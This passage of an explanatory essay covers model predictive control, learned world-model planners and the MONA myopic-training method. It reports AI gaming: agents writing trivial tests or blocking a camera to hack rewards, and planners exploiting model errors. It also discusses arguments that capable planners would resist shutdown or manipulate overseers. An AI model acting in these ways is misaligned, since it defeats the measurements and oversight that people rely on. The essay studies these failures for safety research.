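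$$\hat\ell(x,u) = \ell(x,u) + \gamma\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V^\star(x^+)] - \mathbb{E}[V^\star(\hat x^+)]\bigr).$$

For each action, the new stage cost includes a correction for the future costs that the model fails to predict. If the model is exact, the correction is zero.

The proof is short. In a one-step plan, the terminal cost cancels the subtracted term and leaves $Q^\star(x,u)$, which the optimal action minimizes. In an $N$-step plan with a deterministic model, the same cancellation happens at every step, and the total becomes

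$$Q^\star(x_0,u_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\bigl[Q^\star(\hat x_k,u_k) - V^\star(\hat x_k)\bigr].$$

Each bracketed term is the extra cost of a suboptimal action in a predicted state, so it is never negative and is zero when the action is optimal. The planner minimizes the sum by choosing the truly optimal action in every state it predicts. Most of those states will never occur, but the first one is the machine's actual state.

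For the tripling system, with no discount, $V^\star(x)=9.11x^2$. The new stage cost is

$$x^2+u^2+9.11\,\bigl[(3x+u)^2-(2x+u)^2\bigr] \approx 46.5x^2+18.2xu+u^2 .$$

The table compares one-step plans for the possible pairs of model and stage cost. The first three rows are the same at every horizon.

| Model | Stage cost | Terminal cost | Action | Predicted multiplier | Actual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
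| $3x+u$ | $x^2+u^2$ | $9.11x^2$ | $-2.70x$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $2x+u$ | $x^2+u^2$ | $4.24x^2$ | $-1.62x$ | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| $2x+u$ | $46.5x^2+18.2xu+u^2$ | $9.11x^2$ | $-2.70x$ | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| $3x+u$ | $46.5x^2+18.2xu+u^2$ | $9.11x^2$ | $-3.60x$ | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The controllers in the first and third rows behave identically. The extra terms in the third row's stage cost make up for a model that underestimates how fast the state grows, and don't reflect what anyone wanted. Someone who read that stage cost without the model would probably conclude that the designers care 46 times as much about distance as about effort. The term $18.2xu$ would look like a reward for violent corrections, some of which make the whole stage cost negative.

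In the fourth row, an engineer has corrected the model but not the cost. The controller now overshoots the target at every step and incurs a total intended cost of 22.0 from $x=1$, compared with 9.11 before the correction. With two-step plans, the computed cost has no minimum, and the solver would push the action to whatever limit it has. A more accurate model can therefore make a controller worse if its cost was compensating for errors in the old model.

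### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires that the real problem have a finite value function and that the value stay finite in the states the model predicts under the optimal policy. If hitting a wall had infinite cost and the model predicted that optimal driving leads through one, the theorem would not cover that plan.

The terminal cost can be dropped only if the horizon is unlimited and the discounted value of the predicted state fades to zero. Gros and Zanon show what happens when the second condition fails, using a system whose true next state is $x+u$ but whose model predicts $2x+u$. The intended cost is $x^2+2u^2$, and the optimal rule is $u=-0.5x$. Under this rule, the model predicts that the state grows by half at every step. With the right terminal cost, the planner still follows the rule. Without a terminal cost, an unlimited plan that must bring the predicted state to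 rest starts with $u=-1.33x$. The real system stays stable under that rule, but its total cost from $x=1$ is 5.1 instead of 2.

*Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, 2022) extends the result to planners that do not discount. Such a planner can still act optimally for a discounted objective, because the modified stage cost absorbs the discount. Even with a perfect model, this requires changing the stage cost by $-(1-\gamma)$ times the expected value of the next state. So an auditor who finds equal weights on all the steps of a plan can't infer that the designers care equally about early and late costs.

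### Costs tuned by experience

The formula for $\hat\ell$ is no use as a recipe, since it contains $V^\star$, and anyone who had $V^\star$ could act optimally without a long plan. Gros and Zanon instead give the planner adjustable costs, constraints and model, and let reinforcement learning tune them. After each real step, the program calculates

$$\tau = \ell + \gamma V_\theta(x^+) - Q_\theta(x,u),$$

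where $V_\theta$ and $Q_\theta$ are the plan costs that the planner itself computes with its current parameters $\theta$. The number $\tau$ measures how much more the step and its aftermath seem to cost than the planner had computed beforehand. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. It needs a finite cost for every violation, because nothing can be averaged with an infinite penalty, so the limits on the state have to become soft constraints.

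Gros and Zanon tried this on a simulated industrial evaporator, which had to keep its product's concentration above 25% while using little steam and cooling water. The planner's model treated several flows and temperatures as constant, although they varied at random. Learning made the controller aim for a higher concentration, so the concentration fell below the limit less often, and reduced the economic cost by about 7% compared with a controller tuned from the model alone. When the simulation matched the model exactly, learning left the parameters almost unchanged. From a naive starting point, the parameters had not settled even after 100,000 samples.

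In another experiment, a disturbance kept pushing the state across a lower bound, and the controller learned to keep its distance from that bound, partly by changing the cost and partly by adding a constant drift to the model. The model's other coefficients did not converge to the true ones. In a second run, where the learning program could not change the model, the controller became cautious mainly by tightening its bounds, and it performed less well. An auditor can therefore find the same caution in the cost, the constraints or the model, depending on which of them the learning program is allowed to change.

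Later work has applied the idea to harder systems. Esfahani and Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, tune a ten-step controller for a simulated chemical reactor whose model has several coefficients wrong by 10 to 20%. They adjust the terminal cost and the weights on states and actions to achieve a low running cost. To guard against instability, they also penalize parameter settings under which the planner's computed cost rises from one step to the next. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) adapts the model, stage cost and terminal cost of a controller for walking robots.

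Esfahani and Velni call such controllers more interpretable than deep neural networks, and an engineer can indeed inspect each plan and see which constraints were active. But the weights become harder to interpret when they are tuned for performance. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) lists the weights used to score several controllers alongside the planning weights that gave a predictive controller the best score. For a quadrotor drone, both lists give the first state variable a weight of 100, but the weight on effort is 0.01 in the scoring cost and 0.83 in the tuned controller. Someone who read the designers' priorities from the tuned weights would overestimate their concern about rotor effort by a factor of 83. For a cart balancing a pole, tuning more than doubled two of the four state weights and left a third unchanged.

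Some weights have even less to do with anyone's wishes. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) tunes a robot arm's weights for both low cost and short computing time, because the solver has only two milliseconds per plan. A weight may therefore be high only because it helps the solver converge faster.

The cost function that scored the closed loop during tuning is better evidence of what the designers wanted than the one inside the planner. An auditor should ask for both, along with the version of the model that the weights were tuned for. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025), people do this scoring by comparing pairs of trajectories. Good results took 50 closed-loop trajectories and a few hundred comparisons. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured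 Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes learning programs that adjust the weights, terminal cost and model in real time, and warns that this adds safety risks. If tuning continues in service, an investigator needs a log of the parameters at the moment of the accident, since the current ones may differ.

### Learned terminal costs

A program can also learn the terminal cost separately, as an estimate of the value function. Reiter and colleagues describe the simplest method, which starts with any guess $V$ and, after each observed step from $x$ to $x^+$, moves $V(x)$ a little towards $\ell+\gamma V(x^+)$. With enough data and a shrinking step size, the estimate converges to the expected future cost of the policy that produced the data. This can be well above the lowest attainable cost. For example, a terminal cost learned from a clumsy driver estimates the future cost if that driver continued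 from each state.

The discount factor also matters, and it may appear only in the training script. Suppose the faulty machine from earlier costs 1 per step to leave faulty and 12 to repair, and is never repaired in the training data. With $\gamma=0.9$, the learned value of the faulty state is a cost of $1/(1-0.9)=10$. A one-step planner with the same discount compares a cost of 12 for repairing with $1+0.9\times10=10$ for waiting, so it always waits. With $\gamma=0.95$, the learned value is 20, and the planner repairs at once. The discount of 0.9 has the same effect here as a ten-step horizon, which a reader could not infer from the planner's one-step horizon.

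### A robot that plans towards a picture

In some recent robots, nearly everything that the planner uses is learned. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a family of world models on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. It follows the approach of V-JEPA 2-AC, a 2025 system from Meta. An operator shows the robot a photograph of the finished task. A fixed neural network, the encoder, turns the photograph and the current camera images into lists of numbers called features. The world model predicts how the features will change under a series of actions, and the planner searches for the series that minimizes

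$$\|\hat z_{t+H} - z_g\|_1 ,$$

the sum of absolute differences between the predicted features after $H$ steps and those of the photograph. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. In the terms of predictive control, this is a terminal cost with no stage cost.

Planning is slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC and about four minutes for a comparable planner that predicts whole images. RoboJEPA needs several seconds per plan on multiple processors. The table compares its success rates on a real robot arm, in percent, with those of two systems that take text instructions. Zholus and colleagues caution that the comparison is loose because the text systems had extra training on data from this type of robot.

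| | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST (text) | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 (text) | 5 | 0 | 53 |

All the RoboJEPA models use the same encoder, so they have the same cost function, but they behave differently. Only those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. In a simulated kitchen, the arm got stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle when controlled by small models but went around it when controlled by larger ones. The difference came entirely from the models' predictions, though an observer might think the robots with smaller models cared less about holding on to things.

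Feature distance is also a rough measure of progress. A position just behind a wall may look close to the goal but be far from it by any open route. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) tested how often feature distance and the length of the permitted path to the goal rank two positions in the same order. The rankings agreed for 71.9% of pairs with the original features, and a small trained adapter raised this to 85.8%.

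### Harms outside the model

RoboJEPA's cost depends only on the predicted last frame. If the arm knocks over a glass in view of the cameras, that frame changes and the cost probably rises. If the glass is out of view, or the arm narrowly misses someone's hand on the way, the cost stays the same.

Adding a term to the cost function doesn't help if the model can't predict what the term measures. Suppose the designers of the car that brakes late at red lights add a large penalty for forcing the driver behind to brake. Their model, like many simple ones, assumes that all other traffic keeps its present speed whatever the car does. It therefore predicts that the driver behind won't brake under any plan, so the new term never affects which plan the car chooses, however high its weight. Anyone who read only the cost function would wrongly conclude that the car avoids making the driver behind brake.

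A deterministic model that predicts only the most likely future will usually predict that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, so even a collision penalty of a million points has no effect on the plan. If the model gives probabilities, the planner multiplies each penalty by the probability of the outcome. Doubling the predicted probability of a collision then changes the plan exactly as doubling the penalty would, so whoever decides how cautious the predictions should be also sets the weight on safety.

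### Plans that exploit errors

The planner compares many candidates and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. A candidate's predicted cost can be low because the candidate is good or because the model underestimates its cost, so random model errors do more harm than they would if the planner encountered them at random. Suppose 300 plans each have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will then be about 7. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that this kind of search concentrates on action sequences for which the model's errors are favourable, and these sequences may be rare in the training data.

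Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a plan's success changes as the planner searches longer. Their planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones similar to these, and repeats this 30 times. They carried out the current best plan after every round, in a simulator where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At the 30th round, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that the search had solved at some point.

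The problem is much worse in some systems than in others. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. Most of these tests ran a single search without replanning. Replanning gives a receding-horizon controller a chance to recover, but it does not remove the problem. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, a controller that replanned succeeded 70% of the time, and preventing these false plans raised its success rate to 81%.

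Keeping the actions within the range of the training data helped on the wall task, but more than a third of solved problems were still lost. Tian and colleagues also could not reliably recognize a bad plan from the model's output. Wherever they could compare a successful early plan with a failed later one, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost. A falling predicted cost is therefore weak evidence that a controller with a learned model is working well.

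An independent check did help. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the sum of the actions between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The bad plans on that task had exploited mismatches between the recorded positions and the images in the training data, and a model retrained on corrected data reached 82%. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead addresses model errors by updating the world model after each action, before planning again. The formula for scoring plans stays the same, but the behaviour it produces can change during a single task.

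### LeCun's design for general AI

Some researchers want to build much more capable machines in this way. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, proposes an AI system that chooses its actions by planning with a learned world model, and describes the procedure as identical to model predictive control. One module estimates the state of the world, another predicts what a series of actions would lead to, and an "actor" searches for the series with the lowest cost. The cost has several parts:

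- An intrinsic cost, which the designers fix, measures the machine's "discomfort".
- A trainable critic estimates future intrinsic cost, as a learned terminal cost does.
- A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal.
- Guardrail costs, which the machine can't change, apply to every predicted state along the way.

For long tasks, LeCun stacks several planners. The top one might break a trip from New York to Paris into reaching the airport and catching a flight. Each step becomes the goal of a planner below, down to commands like those sent to muscles. Guardrails apply at every level. LeCun would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the critic.

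LeCun says that such systems would be steerable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The argument has some force, because a large language model has no separate place where its objective is written, whereas these systems can only do what minimizes their costs, and their designers can read and fix some of those costs. But when guardrails are terms in a sum, other terms can outweigh them, as with any soft constraint, unless the guardrails' weights are infinite. Guardrails also apply to the world model's predictions, so they can't penalize a harm that the world model leaves out.

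In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, raised a more basic objection to an earlier account of the design. He argued that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. LeCun had suggested drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable planner with any of these has reasons to prevent people from switching it off or changing it, because it could no longer satisfy the drive if they did. Something else in the cost would have to make it care about people, and LeCun had only briefly sketched that part.

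Byrnes tried to fill in the sketch. People might score video of the machine's surroundings for signs that the humans in it are content, and engineers could train a network on the scores, freeze it, and make it part of the intrinsic cost. But humans strapped to beds and given endless morphine might praise the machine all day, and the network might score this highly. This case would be unlike anything in the training data, and the planner would be searching for exactly the cases the network overrates. Freezing the network protects it from tampering but also preserves these mistakes. The critic adds a second opportunity for error because it has to estimate how untried plans would score.

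Byrnes and others discussed several replies:

- The designers could leave out hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes answered that the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives similar reasons to resist control.
- People could treat the machine well, since humans have these drives too and can be good colleagues. But humans also have built-in motives for kindness, and Byrnes pointed out that good treatment does not make a sociopath kind.
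- The cost could take the world model's internal features as input instead of raw video. This raises a new problem, because the features change as the world model learns. A cost that never changes would then be reading inputs whose meaning does.
- The designers could draw on what AI has already learned about people, either from a video model trained to predict human feelings or from a language model that reasons well about ethics. Byrnes knew of no method that turns such a system into a suitable intrinsic cost.

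The last suggestion looks stronger now than in 2023, because language models have become much better at such judgements. But the planner would still be searching against a learned score, and the experiments by Tian and colleagues show how a search can find plans that a learned predictor gets wrong, even in a toy world with one wall. Their remedy worked because the planner has an exact record of the actions it planned and can check the predictions against it. There is no equally exact record for checking a score for human welfare.

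Another participant doubted that the modules' labels were accurate, since values could leak into the one called the world model. Byrnes still thought the separation was useful, because engineers know where each part is stored, what it does and how it is updated. The linear experiment by Gros and Zanon gives the doubt some support. Their controller had separate parts for cost and model, but the learning program adjusted both to make the planner's computed costs match the costs incurred. It did not aim to make the model's predictions accurate, and the model's coefficients did not converge to the true ones.

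## Keeping the training horizon short as a safety measure

A system that searches for high scores can find plans that score higher than they should, and it has more such plans to find when it learns from long stretches of activity. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose deliberately making an agent myopic. The agent learns to do well only at its current step, while an overseer (a person or another AI system) judges whether that step will turn out well later. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, describes an agent that imitates a person and gives the future no weight, so it would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier.

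### Planning horizon and training horizon

A receding-horizon controller plans only a short way ahead when it acts. Myopic training instead limits the training process, so that only an action's near-term consequences affect whether training makes that action more likely.

A planner with a learned terminal cost can have a short planning horizon and a long training horizon. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports one test of such a planner in which five-step plans eventually did as well as nine-step plans, though one-step plans did much worse.

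Short-horizon training can produce longer-horizon behavior. For example, a language model that learns to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph, because people wrote its training text with whole paragraphs in mind.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want, at least two of which are needed for the hack to work.

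Training goes as follows:

1. The agent works through a task, and the program records each state and action.
2. Each action receives its immediate reward, $r^I$.
3. The overseer adds an approval score, $r^A$, for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The score must not depend on what the action actually led to.
4. The program cuts the record into single steps and treats each as a complete task.
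5. It makes actions with a high total score more likely. Rewards from later steps never count in favour of an earlier action.

In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr],$$

while MONA trains it to maximize

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The approval replaces the sum over future rewards, much as a terminal cost replaces the costs after the end of a plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy, MONA produces an optimal policy. If the approval equals the future reward expected under a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

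The agent repairs the faulty machine only if the approval for repairing exceeds the approval for waiting by more than 11, the same threshold as for the terminal cost of a one-step plan. If the overseer underrates the repair and sets the difference at 8, the agent doesn't repair the fault. Experience can correct this mistake only if the overseer learns from it, because the agent doesn't consider the costs of later steps when it decides.

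Farquhar and colleagues also analyse what the agent has an incentive to influence. Under ordinary training, this includes every later state and reward, whereas under MONA it is only the present state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to impress the overseer with an action that looks better than it is.

### Tests that are too easy

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A second copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

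Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Both methods used the same rewards, with the grade for the tests serving as approval. They differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests. Because the model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer.

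After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input. Later in training, the programs returned a constant. The MONA model sorted the list. It received less training reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

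MONA removed the incentive to learn to write easy tests, because the benefit of an easy test comes one step later. It didn't penalize them, since a grader who ignores coverage can give full marks to ten copies of one correct test. MONA does nothing to prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that checks for each test input and returns the expected answer.

### Blocking the camera

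The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid, where an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can earn nearly twice as much if it first blocks the camera's view with a box and then gets both boxes into the hole.

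Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for an agent that should deliver only one box, and used that policy's value function as the approval. The agent delivered one box when the training horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was longer. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

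When MONA training started from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, the agent unlearned the habit. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

Heath (2026) repackaged the experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* and replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour and the probability that it was part of hacking, and the difference between these probabilities served as the approval. The first two rows of the table come from data that the original team released, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval.

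| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent neither hacked nor did the task in about 88% of cases. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that fails at almost everything rarely gets the chance to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The exact approval behind the 99.9% came from a policy that already solved the task, so that figure shows only what MONA achieves with an ideal overseer.

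### Values in the approval

Under MONA, the agent's long-run values come mainly from the overseer's forecasts and from the overseer's view of which futures are good. Someone auditing such an agent would need the approval scores and the instructions behind them, because the immediate reward may say nothing about the future. The source of the approval matters too. Farquhar and colleagues list six possibilities, roughly from safest to least safe:

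1. The overseer approves an action if it would help the overseer finish the task personally.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A prediction market or a research team makes the forecast. Traders might notice a hack, expect it to earn a high reward, and raise the forecast without warning anyone.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the result. The agent then gains by nudging the overseer towards a hack.
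5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. Any hack that works in the simulator can then earn approval.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer passes the final reward back to each action. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. Options further down the list base approval more on results, which include the gains from unnoticed hacks. For example, if the approval for a set of tests depended on how well the later program scored, ten trivial tests would earn top approval. Their remaining experiment, on loan applications, showed the same contrast between the two training methods, but hacking returned when they based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished each case.

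Leaving outcomes out of training can make it harder for an agent to learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have had difficulty producing it. MONA agents will generally earn less measured reward than agents with ordinary training, so the method makes sense only where people distrust the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could still detect and correct.

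A designer can recover some performance by extending the training horizon to $M$ steps and adding approval at the end, which gives the training objective the same form as a receding-horizon plan. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and hacking more likely, but not always. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

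### Objections and replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020. In his example, an overseer approves whatever seems likely to bring in more berries. The agent learns to seek power and resources because they help it collect berries, just as it would if it were rewarded for each berry. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. In Shah's view, a small error in a reward can give a catastrophe a high reward, but a small error in approval rarely leads an overseer to approve of one.

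Ngo answered that an attentive overseer could correct a reward just as well. An overseer who judges actions by their expected outcomes might also approve every step of a manipulative plan. Ngo and Shah traced much of their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences will be. Shah thought they could if the overseer was more capable than the agent, for instance with help from other AI systems. The test-writing experiment somewhat supports Shah's view, since the grader checked whether tests were correct without forecasting anything. However, that task had only two steps.

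After MONA appeared, critics asked whether an agent would learn to please its overseer without getting anything done. The authors replied that an overseer can correct a mistake at the next step. For example, if an agent booking a restaurant table opens the menu by mistake and the overseer approves, the overseer can then approve going back. They expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. This reply works best for agents no more capable than their overseers. With a much more capable agent, the overseer might not recognize the mistake at the next step either.

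Critics also asked why AI companies weren't already using the method if it worked. The authors replied that it lowered measured reward and that there was little serious reward hacking at the time.

The MONA paper agrees with the critics that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking. An agent could acquire goals of its own and choose an action now that commits its later self to them. MONA's rewards give it no incentive to do so, but they don't rule it out. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that short training episodes can also produce long-term goals if they are meant to teach long-term optimization. MONA's approval is meant to teach this, because it rewards actions for their expected usefulness later.

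### Long-run steering by myopic learners

Even without such goals, a learner that gives the future no weight can end up acting as if the future mattered to it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game that an agent plays against its past self. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains 1 point at the next step. It can't see its earlier moves.

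| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is always better for the present step, so a myopic agent should defect. With a discount factor of zero, a simple learning algorithm almost always defected, but Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs.

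Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections usually follow cooperation and earn 0.5, so the estimate for defecting slowly rises. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. Most defections then follow other defections and earn −0.5, so the estimate for defecting quickly falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

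Selection among learners had a similar effect. In population-based training, many learners run in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the program tends to copy cooperators, although each learner's own updates depend only on the present step. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common. A team that trained several agents with MONA and kept the one with the best results after a month would introduce the same kind of selection.

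As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. This lowered cooperation to near the simple algorithm's level in most settings, though it stayed as high as 20% in some small populations.

Keeping the training horizon short failed as a safety measure in a simulated news service. The learners only had to predict clicks, but showing an article made users more interested in its topic and affected whether they came back. Population-based training made the learners more accurate, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so it shows how selection among learners can amplify them but not how large they are in a real service.

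### Recommenders that change their users

The horizon still makes a difference. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports results from simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Some preferences made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. A recommender that learned to maximize long-term engagement pushed users towards those preferences, and a myopic recommender did so less strongly.

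Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's choices by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. They also trained some recommenders to maximize the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
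| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The myopic recommender had the better total when engagement was the only objective, but the long-horizon one did better under the new objective because it could plan to avoid unwanted shifts. A short horizon limited the damage when the objective ignored these shifts, but became a handicap once the objective accounted for them. The size of the improvement is weak evidence about real users, because the simulation was designed to favour manipulation and the new objective is the same sum reported in the last column.

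*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly describes the horizon as a useful but imperfect way to control the incentive to influence people.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from a real service. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had nearly 5,000 users, according to a press release (Nature Asia, *Social sciences*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change, partly because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. The experiment compared feeds, not training horizons, so it can't show whether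 a myopic recommender would have shifted opinions less.

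## Auditing a controller's objective from its behaviour

Outsiders who study a social network's feed can observe only what it shows people. The auditor of a controller can often read the program as well, rerun the planner and exchange its parts. The work goes best in this order:

1. Collect everything that determines the action: the written cost, the constraints, the prediction model, the horizon, the solver settings and any learned parameters.
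2. Compute the implied cost, or estimate it at the states in the log.
3. Compare the logged plans with what the machine did.
4. Infer an objective from the actions alone.
5. Look for rival objectives that fit the same actions, and test the controller where the rivals predict different ones.
6. Repeat the steps after every change to a part.

Inferring a controller's objective from its behaviour can be useful even when the written cost is on file, because the file may describe an older version and a learned part may have no readable cost. If the inferred objective conflicts with the written one, the file probably omits something that affects the actions.

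### Files and logs

The auditor can run the eight reward checks on the written cost straight away. Solver settings are easier to overlook. Many solvers improve a plan in rounds and stop when time runs out. Suppose the solver in the three-step controller of the tripling system, $x_{\text{next}} = 3x + u$, starts from zero and closes 65% of the remaining gap to the best action, $-2.54x$, in each round. After two rounds it returns $-2.23x$, and the state shrinks by 23% at each step. If it stops after one round, with the same cost, model and horizon, it returns $-1.65x$, and the state grows by 35% at each step.

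*Closed-Loop Finite-Time Analysis of Suboptimal Online Control* (2023) bounds how much performance a linear system loses when its solver stops before reaching the optimum. The bound depends on how fast the solver converges and on the length of the system's path. An auditor therefore needs the solver's iteration limit, stopping tolerance and starting guess.

With linear dynamics and no active constraints, the implied cost follows from the fake Riccati equation. For other planners, an auditor can estimate it one state at a time by running the planner from a logged state with $N$ steps and again with $N-1$. The estimate is the written stage cost minus what the extra step added to the planner's total cost. States where the estimate is far below the written cost are good places to test, because the horizon has a lot of influence there.

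The auditor needs a log of whole plans to separate errors in the model from the effects of replanning. The auditor checks the model by comparing the next state each plan predicted with the state that followed, and checks replanning by comparing each plan's second action with the action the machine took at that step. In the lane example, the predicted states match but the actions differ, so the difference comes from the moving horizon. For a car with two commands and six state variables, a thirty-step plan contains 240 numbers, so logging ten plans a second takes about 35 megabytes an hour.

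The logged plan costs can also be used to bound the total cost. In *Horizon Adaptation for Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers with guaranteed Degree of Suboptimality*, Pannek (2011) divides the fall in plan cost from one step to the next by the stage cost just incurred. The lowest ratio in the log can serve as the fraction $\alpha$ in the performance bound described earlier. In the lane example, the plan cost falls from 0.8 to 0.128 while the car incurs a stage cost of 0.68. The ratio is 0.988 at every step, so the total cost can't exceed 0.8/0.988, or about 0.81.

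The check takes almost no extra computation, because the controller computes all the values anyway, as *Stability of Constrained Adaptive Model Predictive Control Algorithms* (2011) points out. Low ratios very close to the target don't necessarily indicate a problem. Pannek warns that a computer acting at fixed intervals can often keep a system only near its target, and the inequality then fails there.

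### What first actions reveal

Inverse optimal control usually starts from a complete optimal plan or from the rule of a controller with an unlimited horizon. An observer of a receding-horizon controller has neither, because they see only the first action of each plan.

In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) work out what an observer can infer from such observations when the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and there are no constraints. The observer knows the dynamics and the horizon. The cost may include linear terms, which shift the target. Multiplying the whole cost by a constant doesn't change any action, so Jin et al. fix the scale of the action weights.

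The first action from a state $x$ then always has the form

$$u = Mx + b,$$

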